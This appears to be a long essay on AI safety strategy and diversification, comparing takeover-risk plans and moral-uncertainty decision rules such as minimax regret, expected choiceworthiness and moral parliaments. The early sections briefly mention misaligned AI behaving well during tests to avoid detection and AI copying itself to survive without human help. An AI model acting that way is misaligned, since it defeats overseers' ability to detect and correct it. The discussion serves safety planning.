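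On Greenblatt's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the overall chance of takeover by 0.68 points. If Plans C and D together have a 60 per cent chance of happening, and better work inside AI companies would cut the takeover risk under them by two points, that work would lower the overall risk by 1.2 points. Diplomats would have to shift nearly two points of probability from Plan E to Plan A to achieve the same reduction. Both men think an international agreement would be the best outcome, so they disagree mostly about how much diplomacy or company research can achieve.

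### Depth-first and breadth-first plans

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), Michael Dickens criticises plans that work only if a long series of assumptions is true. He calls them "depth-first" because they follow one path to safe superintelligence. A "breadth-first" plan combines several actions that depend on different assumptions, so that some still work when others fail. His main example of a depth-first plan is Google's April 2025 plan, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. He lists eight of its assumptions.

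| What Google plans to do | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Work out how to handle more capable systems once it understands them better | 1. Capabilities improve fairly predictably, with no unexpectedly large jumps |
| | 2. There is enough time to develop safeguards after a new capability appears |
| Introduce stricter measures when systems become dangerous enough | 3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous |
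| | 4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if they exist |
| Use AI to help align more powerful AI | 5. People can align the AI that does this work, or spot its misalignment, or supervise it well enough that alignment isn't necessary |
| | 6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of on something more profitable |
| | 7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat |
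| | 8. An AI below the level of superintelligence can solve alignment at all |

Dickens thinks some of these are likely and others questionable, and the plan needs all of them. He wrote most of the article soon after Google published its plan, and says he is unsure how company plans have changed since.

The plan is somewhat more robust than the list suggests. The fifth condition already contains three alternatives. As Dickens acknowledges, Google also has two defences. It tries to stop its models from pursuing bad goals, and separately tries to limit the harm if they do. A sudden jump in capabilities might therefore defeat the first but not the second.

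Counting conditions can also penalise people for stating their assumptions clearly. Google states that it assumes no discontinuous improvements. A company that promised only to "develop AI responsibly" would give critics fewer conditions to count, but its plan would be no more likely to work. Dickens notes that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to the probability that they all hold together, which is what matters.

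He would keep depth-first plans, because somebody has to work out each path in detail. But he wants companies to say what they will do if a step fails, and governments to require plans for a set list of possible futures, including different speeds of AI progress. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* does something similar for an imaginary developer called Magma, which might automate its safety work until its human researchers are no longer needed, or help bring about a long coordinated pause.

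Dickens considers Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) the broadest published plan. It considers four scenarios and what each would need to end well. Barnett and Scher favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. Dickens reads their analysis as showing that this route depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. If he is right, a broad comparison of plans can give people a reason to concentrate on one.

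Readers of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* disagreed about how many real alternatives exist. One suggested adding cheap measures that cannot interfere with anything else, such as paying authors to write stories about well-behaved AI for use in training data. If ten such measures each had an independent 5 per cent chance of making the difference, the chance that at least one did would be 40 per cent. But 5 per cent is generous for a collection of stories, and if each measure's chance were half a per cent, the combined chance would be only about 5 per cent.

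Another reader asked what a breadth-first plan could consist of. This reader thought nothing would help if a single 16-hour training run could produce a vastly superhuman AI without warning. Otherwise, the reader thought, people would have to build a series of AI systems, each aligning the next, and the main choice would be how fast to go. This argument leaves out misuse and war, but it is a fair challenge to Dickens's scheme, because naming three actions for AI that depend on different conditions is much harder than labelling them X, Y and Z.

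### The case for one shared plan

Other people in AI safety think the field already has plenty of variety and lacks a plan that covers the whole problem. They ask whether AI would be safe if a given project succeeded completely. If researchers found a method for controlling even a superintelligent system with bad goals, somebody would still have to make sure every developer in the world used the method. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, somebody would have to check that they complied and that nobody else carried on.

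Supporters of a shared plan think that neither researchers nor policy experts consider it their job to get safety methods adopted and enforced worldwide. Researchers may assume that policy experts will do this, while the policy experts are busy with export controls or bioterrorism. Each group could do excellent work and still leave the gap. A greater variety of plans would not necessarily close it, because ten independent groups could all neglect the same dull task.

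Even a bad plan, once published, would make the gap visible. Critics could point to the weakest step, and funders could pay people to work on it. Some supporters want a rule that a plan stays in place until someone offers a better one, so that criticism leads to improvements instead of leaving the field with no plan. A published plan would also help newcomers, who otherwise have to work out the field's priorities from scattered papers and conversations.

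Existing plans often fall short of this. *What's the short timeline plan* says that the published lists of what to do if transformative AI arrives soon are insufficient for the stakes, though it accepts that their authors never meant them to be complete. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* criticizes plans that rely on universal cooperation or say little more than "solve alignment somehow". It says a real plan specifies who does what, when, how and why.

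A shared plan could unite the whole field behind a mistake. Early agreement might also take money away from an unfashionable idea that would have worked. Supporters of a shared plan reply that if exploring many ideas is best, the plan should include that exploration and a date for reviewing the results. That answers the objection in principle, but whoever maintains the plan would still influence which ideas looked respectable enough to explore. People would also have to agree on a plan, and the committed supporters of the strategies in the grid above disagree about basic facts.

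### Three weaker plans or one stronger plan

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the case for each side. Suppose a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold, each with a 90 per cent chance. The plan then has only a 43 per cent chance of working (0.9⁸). With three such plans whose conditions are completely separate, the chance that at least one works would be about 82 per cent. But people and money are limited, so splitting them among three plans may make each condition less likely to hold.

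| Chance that each condition holds | One plan succeeds | At least one of three plans succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 82% |
| 85% | 27% | 61% |
| 80% | 17% | 42% |

If splitting the effort lowers the chance of meeting each condition to 85 per cent, three plans are still clearly better than one full-strength plan. At 80 per cent they are slightly worse, with a 42 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, against 43 per cent for the single plan. Losing ten percentage points on each of eight conditions cuts a plan's chance of success by more than half.

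Dickens is therefore right that a plan with a long chain of likely steps can still be likely to fail, and that a few real alternatives can nearly double the chance of success. But alternatives also have drawbacks, as supporters of concentration rightly argue. The 42 per cent figure is also optimistic, since it is correct only if the three plans share no conditions and never obstruct each other.

Pursuing a second plan takes very little away from the first if AI safety funders have more money than good projects to fund in their favourite plan, but it could set the first back severely if both plans need the same few dozen specialists.

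The chance of success rises if people can combine parts of different plans. Suppose three plans have the same eight steps, and each step has an independent 80 per cent chance of working in each plan. If a success in one plan can replace a failure in another, a step fails only when all three versions fail, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. All eight steps then succeed about 94 per cent of the time. If the plans can't share parts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 42 per cent.

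Whole AI plans are not that interchangeable, because a treaty with China cannot replace a test for dangerous capabilities, but some of their parts are. For example, three teams could develop different tests, and any developer could use whichever worked. This supports Dickens's wish for breadth inside each part of a plan and casts some doubt on his view that breadth at the top level matters most. It also supports a shared plan, since separate groups can hardly exchange parts if they don't know what the others are building.

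### One map and several routes

The field can partly reconcile the two sides by sharing a map of the problem without committing everyone to one plan. The map would list what has to happen for AI to be safe, which plans would achieve each part, and what every plan assumes. BlueDot's idea of a coordinated agenda for the field allows for this, since people can do different work under the same agenda. The map would show when five groups were developing similar tests and nobody was working on enforcement.

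It would also have to show which changes of plan are still possible. Martin and colleagues find that the order in which plans are tried matters a great deal. Countries that begin with cooperative development can move to a moratorium by gradually tightening their rules, but those that begin with a race will find it hard to turn back because their rivals will have stopped trusting them. A moratorium can give way to cooperative development, but if chips improve in the meantime, AI might advance very quickly once the limits are lifted. They therefore consider cooperative development a sensible default under uncertainty, as long as there is enough time for it to work.

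A default is useful only if people agree in advance on what would make them abandon it. Martin and colleagues suggest several triggers for a moratorium, including AI that can copy itself and survive without human help, AI that can fully automate AI research, and the first human death deliberately caused by a misaligned system. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty that would impose a pause only when AI reached specified dangerous capabilities. Governments that would never accept a pause today might agree to one conditional on evidence they don't expect to see.

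A backup plan helps only if people recognise in time that the main plan is failing. If a main plan and an independent backup each have a 43 per cent chance of success, and people always switch when the main plan is failing, the combined chance of success is 68 per cent. If they notice the failure in time in only half of cases, the figure falls to 55 per cent. Misaligned AI may also behave well during tests, so the evidence that would prompt a switch might never appear.

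Backup plans also need work long before anyone uses them. Marsh expects an agreement with China to become harder to verify each year it is delayed, because there will be more AI chips in the world and China will make more of its own. Someone would have to start the chip registry now, while the agreement it is meant for still looks unlikely.

Nobody can order a whole field to change course when a trigger occurs, but companies and governments can at least bind themselves. For example, a company could announce which test result would make it stop training a model, and a government could require it to keep that promise.

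## Whether uncertainty by itself is a reason to diversify

Almost everyone might be wrong about which cause or plan is best, and people who support several often say so, but this doesn't show that they should split their money. Karnofsky's calculation with ten worldviews relied on diminishing returns, which favour splitting even when nobody is in doubt. To see what doubt adds, suppose that each dollar given to a cause does as much good as the one before.

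### Expected value when the estimates are poor

Suppose a donor's whole budget would do 60 units of good in cause A if the reasoning behind A is right, and nothing if it is wrong. In cause B it would do 40 units or nothing. The donor thinks each cause has an even chance of working, independently of the other, so their expected values are 30 and 20. If a share x of the money goes to A, the expected total is 30x + 20(1 − x). This rises with x, so a risk-neutral donor should give everything to A. Each tenth of the budget moved from A to B lowers the expected total by one unit.

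Greater uncertainty does not by itself give a donor a reason to diversify. If A had a 10 per cent chance of doing 300 units of good and otherwise did nothing, its expected value would still be 30. A donor who thinks A's chance of working is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent should calculate with 50. Doubt can change which cause has the higher expected value, for instance when a sceptical donor discounts an extraordinary claim, but the donor should then give only to that cause. If the two expected values are exactly equal, splitting the donation has the same expected value as giving it all to either cause.

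Brian Tomasik (2013) likewise concludes that donors to large charities that can readily use more money should be roughly risk neutral and should not diversify. He makes an exception for small start-up charities because returns diminish and donors learn from trying several, not because of uncertainty as such. Justifying a split by uncertainty alone requires a different rule from maximising expected value.

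### Minimax regret

One candidate is minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A donor's regret is the gap between the good they did and the good they could have done had they known the truth.

| Share given to A | Regret if only A works | Regret if only B works | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 30 |
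| 0% | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Suppose a budget could achieve between 0 and 60 units of good if spent entirely on cause A, or between 0 and 40 if spent entirely on cause B, and that returns are proportional to spending. Backing only A risks a regret of 40, meaning it could achieve 40 units less than the best alternative. Giving 60% to A and 40% to B lowers the maximum regret to 24. When two causes might each achieve nothing, minimizing the maximum regret always divides the money in proportion to their best cases.

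Some supporters call this rule "minimax", which makes it easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best guaranteed result. Maximin gives a different answer here because both causes might fail, so every split guarantees nothing and all splits rank equally. If A were certain to do at least 5 units and B might still do none, maximin would put all the money into A. If the donor knew that exactly one of the two causes would work, maximin would give A only 40 per cent, since that guarantees 24 units either way. The intuition that people should protect themselves against the worst outcome therefore does not support a case for diversifying that rests on minimax regret.

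Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, so the split would still be 60/40 if A had only a one-in-a-million chance of working. The split depends instead on the best case for each cause, and few causes have an obvious upper limit. If someone imagines a way for B to do 4,000 units of good, A's share falls from 60 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Under this rule, someone who accepts that preventing extinction might save 10¹⁶ lives would give almost nothing to malaria nets. Minimax regret divides a budget fairly evenly only among causes whose best cases are of similar size.

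The shares also depend on which other causes are on the list. Adding a third cause that might do 40 units or nothing changes the split to 50/25/25, so A receives twice as much as B instead of one and a half times as much, even though neither A nor B has changed. A third cause with a best case below 24 units would get nothing.

### Caution about one's own impact

Most people who want to spread their giving worry more about achieving nothing than about regret. Giving everything to A leaves a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. A 60/40 split reduces that chance to 25 per cent, but it also lowers the average result from 30 units to 26.

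Risk-averse decision theory can justify this choice. One simple version scores each outcome by the square root of the good done, so the first ten units count for more than the next ten. Giving everything to A then scores 3.9 on average, and the 60/40 split scores 4.3. A donor with these preferences will diversify even though returns don't diminish, as long as the causes don't always succeed or fail together.

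This donor is cautious about the effect of their own gift, a kind of caution that Rethink Priorities calls "difference-making" risk aversion. If the donor instead applied the square root to all the good in the world, and the world already contained a million units, they would give everything to A, because the square root is almost a straight line over the next 60 units.

Caution about one's own impact is open to a serious objection. Suppose two patients have the same fatal disease. A donor can pay for either a treatment with a 60 per cent chance of curing both or a single dose that is certain to cure one of them, chosen by coin toss. A donor who maximises the expected square root of lives saved chooses the single dose, which scores 1 against 0.85 for the other treatment. But each patient would have a 60 per cent chance of living under the first option and only 50 per cent under the second,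 so both would want the donor to choose the first. The donor becomes certain of saving someone only by lowering each patient's chance of survival.

Risk neutrality has disturbing consequences of its own. In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell recalls a prominent longtermist who said he would accept a 49 per cent chance of destroying the world in return for a 51 per cent chance of doubling it and all its value. The gamble raises expected value by 2 per cent, since 0.51 × 2 is 1.02. Taking it ten times in a row would raise expected value by 22 per cent but leave the world about one chance in 800 of surviving.

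Refusing that gamble seems wise, but caution about what happens to the world isn't a reason to divide a donation. It may even be a reason to concentrate on preventing the very worst futures. In an online discussion of Rethink Priorities' work, Michael St Jules expected people with this kind of caution to prioritise "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), if anyone knows how to reduce them.

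Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder shows how much the choice of decision rule matters. The tool divides a budget between global health, animal welfare and existential risk, using estimates of how fast returns diminish and of the chance that work in each area fails or backfires. When the rule is to maximize expected value, most or all of the money usually goes to existential risk. In one example, the whole budget went there even though the researchers had entered pessimistic figures for the chance that work on existential risk succeeds and optimistic ones for the other causes. This happened because the possible payoffs from work on existential risk were thousands of times larger.

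They then kept the same estimates but added a little risk aversion, using a rule that gives less weight to unlikely successes. Under a typical rule of this kind, a 1 per cent chance of success might count as less than 0.1 per cent. The tool now split the budget between global health and animal welfare and gave nothing to existential risk, which had received the whole budget under expected value. A donor who wants to fund all three causes needs another reason to do so. The tool also assumes that results in different causes are independent, which makes any portfolio look better than it is.

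### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Donors can be uncertain about ethics as well as facts. Suppose a donor is 90 per cent confident in a moral theory under which malaria nets would do 10 units of good and preventing extinction none, and 10 per cent confident in a theory under which preventing extinction would do 1,000 units of good and nets none.

The best-known rule for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the theory's reasons for it. For each action, the donor multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. Preventing extinction scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and nets score 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the donor gives all the money to preventing extinction. Prevention would still score higher, by 10 to 9.9, if the donor's confidence in the second theory fell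 to 1 per cent.

A donor who used proportional shares would give a tenth of the money to preventing extinction and the rest to nets. Under a third rule, My Favourite Theory, the donor would give everything to whatever the most credible theory recommends, which here is nets.

Supporters of expected choiceworthiness argue that sensible people handle uncertainty about facts by weighing stakes against probabilities, so it would be odd to handle moral uncertainty differently. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, question this analogy between factual and moral uncertainty because gamblers can count every outcome in dollars, while moral theories may have no common unit. They also think that someone torn between theories should look for a good compromise rather than the best bet.

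Their example is Jane, who is 60 per cent confident in a theory that makes deworming five times as good as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent confident in one that makes soup kitchens five times as good as deworming. If she puts d per cent of her fortune into deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d. That comes to 308 for a 60/40 split and 340 if everything goes to deworming, so under the rule she gives soup kitchens nothing, even though her confidence is almost evenly divided.

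Many people find that hard to accept, and they object even more to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines the decision because its stakes are so high. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. A donor with almost no faith in that religion might still have to fund the charity ahead of malaria nets, because an eternity in hell would be so much worse than an early death.

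Proportional shares avoid this, since a theory that the donor thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being right gets a millionth of the money. But the shares don't depend on how much is at stake. Preventing extinction would get a tenth of the money whether the theory given a 10 per cent chance valued it at 11 units or 11 billion.

### Where proportional shares go wrong

Some choices cannot be divided. A government must either permit a dangerous experiment or forbid it, even if the minister deciding is only 70 per cent in favour. Other choices can be divided, but with disastrous results. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft completely saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Half-blocking both kills all the animals. If nobody blocks either shaft, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive.

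Under proportional shares, someone undecided between counting every animal equally and counting a canary as a quarter of a giraffe would use half the bricks on each shaft, which is the worst option under both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that such people imagine a representative of each theory and ask what the two would agree to. Using a formula from the mathematician John Nash, they multiply the two sides' gains over having no agreement and choose the option with the largest product. If no agreement means half-blocking both shafts, the calculation runs as follows.

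| Option | Value if all animals count equally | Value if a canary counts as a quarter of a giraffe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Leave both shafts open | 18 | 9 | 162 |
| Half-block both shafts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The representatives would leave both shafts open, an option that neither theory ranks first but both rank close to the top. Multiplying one theory's values by a million would multiply every product by a million and leave their order unchanged, so nobody can increase a theory's influence just by raising all its stakes. The representatives also don't need an exchange rate between the theories.

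When the choice is about money, each representative starts with a share of the budget that matches the donor's confidence in the theory it represents. Jane's two representatives have nothing to offer each other, so they spend their shares separately, which gives the 60/40 split. But if the representatives' favourite causes cancel out, as gun-rights and gun-control campaigns might, both would do better by giving everything to a charity they agree does some good, even if each thinks it less than a third as good as its own first choice. Bargaining can end with all the money in one charity, so it supports diversification only when no shared option is good enough.

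### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom first suggested. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the vote. This makes even a small group worth bargaining with, because its favourite might win. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery picking something almost everyone opposes. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can be assumed to keep believing in the lottery.

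In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours pork pie, the meal she would enjoy most. She gives 30 per cent to the view that vertebrates matter too, 10 per cent to the view that all animals do, and 20 per cent to a rule against ever eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would eat the pork pie, though she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. If she chose the meal most likely to be permissible, she would eat linguine with clams, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. The parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, because few delegates want it most but none objects strongly, whereas most object strongly to the pie and some to the clams.

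Expected choiceworthiness would probably lead to the curry too. But it usually leads to extreme options, and to a compromise only when the numbers fall within a narrow range, whereas a parliament is designed to find compromises.

The main weakness of a moral parliament is inconsistency. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three causes in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A foundation that compared its causes two at a time could keep moving money from B to A to C and back to B, paying to close programmes and open new ones each time. Delegates who vote on each grant separately also can't concede one that matters little to them in return for one that matters a lot. The foundation could therefore make a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series.

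Delegates could avoid that inconsistency by settling everything at once, but nobody can think through a lifetime of decisions in one session. Newberry and Ord think some defect of this kind is nearly unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism. Someone who chooses a parliament over expected choiceworthiness has to judge that occasional inconsistency is less bad than letting a theory they barely believe control all their money.

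### What happens when the rules meet real disagreements

Rethink Priorities compared these rules in a second tool, which models a moral parliament. The researchers scored 19 hypothetical projects under each of a range of worldviews. For one test, they used a 2019 survey to make the parliament resemble the effective altruism movement. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds, a quarter of whom cared only about reducing suffering. They then asked how this parliament would fund nine of the projects.

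| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Reducing catastrophic risks |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | AI risk and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | Projects in several cause areas |
| Separate shares, with or without bargaining | The widest spread of all |

The delegates and projects were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the rules. The researchers assumed diminishing returns, but they report the same general pattern without that assumption. This is the clearest evidence that moral uncertainty alone can lead to diversification, though it does so only under some rules, and which rule to use is itself uncertain.

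Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* concludes that people who are properly uncertain about both moral theories and the rules for combining them probably wouldn't strongly favour any of the three main cause areas. The think tank acted on this view in May 2026 by launching the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The fund's model began with 14 worldviews and nine rules for combining them. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it now uses six rules. Each rule produces a complete budget, and the fund averages the six budgets, weighting each by how plausible the researchers find its rule. The first payout, described in Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, was just over $700,000.

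In the launch announcement, Rethink Priorities argued that anyone who puts all their resources into one cause needs extremely high confidence in their judgements about ethics, risk and the effects of their actions. That is true of someone who uses proportional shares, but not of someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness, who might put everything into a cause at 10 per cent confidence or less.

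The fund's last step is also largely circular. If two rules seem equally plausible, and one would put everything into AI safety and the other everything into nets, the average is an even split. In effect, the fund applies proportional shares to the rules themselves. A supporter of expected choiceworthiness would ask why the stakes shouldn't count at this level too, and the same dispute would recur one level up. Averaging is a reasonable way to end the regress, but people who already accept proportional shares will find it much more natural than people who don't.

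Averaging at least makes the result less dependent on some weak inputs. The launch version of the model cut the estimated value of work outside AI safety by 40 per cent, to allow for the chance that AI makes it pointless. That figure came from informal conversations with a few people and the judgement of Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities. Davis reported that raising the cut to 90 per cent would not substantially change the share for animal welfare. Other inputs matter far more. Small changes in the shares of total extinction risk that the researchers attribute to AI, pandemics and nuclear war can move a significant part of the budget.

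### Chappell's defence of diversification for fallible people

In an article published in June 2026, Chappell says he thinks maximising expected choiceworthiness may well be right for ideal agents but is too risky for humans, who often cannot find the flaw in a plausible argument. Anyone who acted on every argument they couldn't refute would be easy for cleverer people to manipulate. But ignoring strange arguments is dangerous too, because people who simply trusted common sense have in the past accepted slavery.

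He recommends imagining a set of "subagents", each of which acts on one credible worldview and controls a share of the resources roughly in proportion to that worldview's credibility. One might work on shrimp welfare, another on the distant future, and another on the most reliable ways of helping people now. If a worldview turns out to be nonsense, only its share is wasted, and some work will still have been done on any strange worldview that turns out to be right.

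Chappell claims only that it is hard to be confident about what would beat this approach, not that it is the best possible one. He accepts that the shares are somewhat arbitrary, and he knows of no good way to let a worldview's stakes affect its share without allowing high-stakes worldviews to dominate again. He is mainly concerned with society as a whole, so, like Ord, he accepts that individuals may do best to specialise in a neglected cause.

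An expected-value maximiser could answer that fallibility is one more thing to estimate, and that allowing for it does not require splitting the money. Suppose one project is worth 1,000 units according to a calculation, and a well-tested rival is worth 10. A donor who thinks such calculations are worthless 95 per cent of the time should value the first project at 50, which is still five times as much as the rival, and give it everything. If the figure is 99.5 per cent, the first project is worth 5 and the rival should get everything.

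Chappell could reply that people who cannot trust the original calculation cannot trust themselves to choose the discount either. The two discounts in that example differ by only 4.5 percentage points, and nobody can judge the reliability of speculative arguments that precisely. A fixed share for each worldview would protect donors from errors in their own calculations, much as a rule against lying protects people who are good at finding excuses to lie. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the claim that people who try to maximise do worse on average than people who stick to rough shares. Chappell gives reasons to believe this but no record of donors who tried each approach.

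He also relies partly on diminishing returns, since he suspects that a correct calculation would favour some diversification and that people's own calculations miss this. A commenter replied that, if so, diminishing returns could justify diversification on their own. Someone who modelled them properly would diversify while maximising expected choiceworthiness, and would have a firmer basis for the shares than an impression of how credible each worldview is.

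Another commenter, Simon, thought returns barely diminish for almost anyone in effective altruism, so this reply would leave most donors backing one option. He still thought diversification was good but said it needed a different justification. The first commenter asked why grant-makers who care about impact then fund so many projects, even within animal welfare. Simon answered that what donors do doesn't prove what they should do, though he agreed that a billionaire might face diminishing returns within animal welfare.

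Both views could be right if returns fall quickly for a single project but slowly for a whole cause. A funder would then spread its money across projects within one cause, as *The one charity theorem* allows, but not across causes.

### Paying to reduce the uncertainty

Like Sempere, the commenter who defended diminishing returns wanted donors to spend more on finding out which cause is best. In the example with causes A and B, a donor who backs A can expect 30 units. If research first showed whether A works, the donor would back A when it does and get 60 units, and otherwise back B and expect 20. That raises the expected total to 40, so the donor could spend up to a quarter of the budget on the research without ending up worse off. The 60/40 split instead lowers the expected total from 30 to 26.

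Research on the less promising cause is worth less. If the donor learned only whether B works, the average would be 35. The accuracy of the research matters even more. A study of A that gave the right answer three times out of four would raise the average only to 32.5, a quarter of the gain from a study that was always right. A study that could not change the donor's choice would be worth nothing.

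By Rethink Priorities' count, effective altruists devoted only 2 per cent of their prioritisation effort in 2025 to comparing specific projects across causes. In the discussion of the Cross-Cause Fund, Vasco Grilo asked whether the fund would support research into the uncertainties behind its model, such as how to compare welfare between species. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities replied that it did not yet do so, but that the work was important and she hoped to include such topics later.

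Research can reduce some of the doubts that lead people to diversify. Biologists can look for evidence that shrimp feel pain, and engineers can test whether a safety measure works. Research is much less likely to settle moral doubts, such as whether it is bad if future people never exist, and some questions about existential risk might be answered only after the danger has passed. Donors with these doubts still have to choose a rule for deciding what to fund.

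### The premise each argument needs

| Argument for spreading resources | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | The best option loses its lead before the money runs out |
| Minimax regret | Limiting the largest regret matters more than the average result, and the best cases are known and similar in size |
| Risk aversion | Donors may accept less good on average for a better chance of having some effect, and the causes do not all fail together |
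| Proportional shares | A theory's influence should depend on its credibility and not on its stakes, and the separate efforts do not cancel out |
| Bargaining between theories | The same starting shares are fair, and no single compromise is better for every side |
| Human fallibility | People who try to maximise do worse on average than people who keep to rough shares |

Only the first of these gives a risk-neutral donor who trusts their own calculations a reason to diversify. Uncertainty supports diversification only when combined with one of the other premises, and most of those are about values, so a donor may reasonably reject them. The claim about human fallibility, however, could be true whatever the donor values, and it is the one that past forecasts and commitments could help to test.

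## Whether a field learns more from several frameworks

The arguments from uncertainty concern how people should act on the beliefs they already have. Pluralists also think that having several frameworks improves those beliefs. The signatories of the 2023 statement, for instance, expect disagreement to lead people to ideas that none of them would have had alone. If so, even a funder who plans to end up backing one approach may want to fund several first to find out which one deserves the money. Philosophers of science have studied this possibility for decades, mostly with simple mathematical models and computer simulations of researchers.

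### Ten researchers and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can fail because each of its members makes a sensible choice. In his parable, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that a person working alone has a better chance with the photographs. So they all use the photographs and never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

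Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could be strong enough to move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, who wrongly defended phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off, long after most chemists had abandoned it.

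A small example shows what a community can gain. Ten researchers can use method A, which has at most a 60 per cent chance of success however many people work on it, or method B, which has at most a 40 per cent chance. Each person who joins a method halves the gap between its current chance and its limit, so A has a 30 per cent chance with one researcher and a 45 per cent chance with two.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
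|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 74% |
| 0 | 10 | 40% |

When all ten people work on A, the last four together add less than one percentage point to the chance of success. There is a 40 per cent chance that A is the wrong method, and adding people cannot change that. If those four worked on B instead, they would have a 37.5 per cent chance of success.

These figures assume that the methods fail independently. If B could work only where A would also work, moving people to it would gain nothing. The best split also depends on how much each person contributes. If each researcher closed only 5 per cent of the remaining gap, putting all ten people on A would give a 24 per cent chance of success, while a six–four split would give 22 per cent. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people has joined. If the whole community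 is barely large enough to make one method work, everybody should join the better one.

The case for dividing researchers among methods rests on diminishing returns, like the case for dividing money between causes. A small field that still has too few people working on its best method may have no reason to divide them yet.

Someone also has to be willing to work on the worse method. Kitcher suggests that ambition may be enough to motivate them. Suppose whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all ten researchers on A, each has a 6 per cent chance, and the first to switch to B raises theirs to 20 per cent. Once six are on A and four on B, nobody gains by switching. People who work on existential risk can seldom win such a prize, because nobody can identify the catastrophe that a particular project prevented. A funder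 who wants some of them to pursue a less promising method will probably have to pay for it directly.

### Followers and mavericks

The researchers in Kitcher's model already know their options. Weisberg and Muldoon simulated a field whose members have to discover them in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Their model placed 10,201 possible approaches to a topic on a square grid, with similar approaches next to each other. Most approaches were worthless, but the grid had two hills, and scientists made more important discoveries the higher they climbed.

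The simulated scientists started at random places on the plain and knew only about nearby squares. "Controls" ignored everyone else and climbed whenever they found a slope. "Followers" preferred squares where others had already done well, while "mavericks" avoided squares that anyone had visited.

Mavericks seemed far better explorers than followers. Four hundred mavericks explored 90 per cent of the valuable squares within 200 rounds, whereas 400 followers got stuck after exploring 17 per cent. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the total to 28 per cent, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers out of dead ends. They thought the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks because they assumed that unconventional research costs more, but they did not include that cost in the model.

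Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), inspected the code and found that a follower with nobody nearby would copy its own previous move, stepping endlessly back and forth between two squares. Controls on the plain stood still 98 per cent of the time. When Alexander and his co-authors fixed the errors and reran the simulation with ten scientists at a time, most of the differences disappeared.

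| Type of scientist | Groups that found both peaks, original | Average rounds needed, original | Groups that found both peaks, corrected | Average rounds needed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Mavericks no longer helped followers either. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the valuable squares on their own and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks were present. The mixed group still explored more in total, but only because it had 50 extra scientists.

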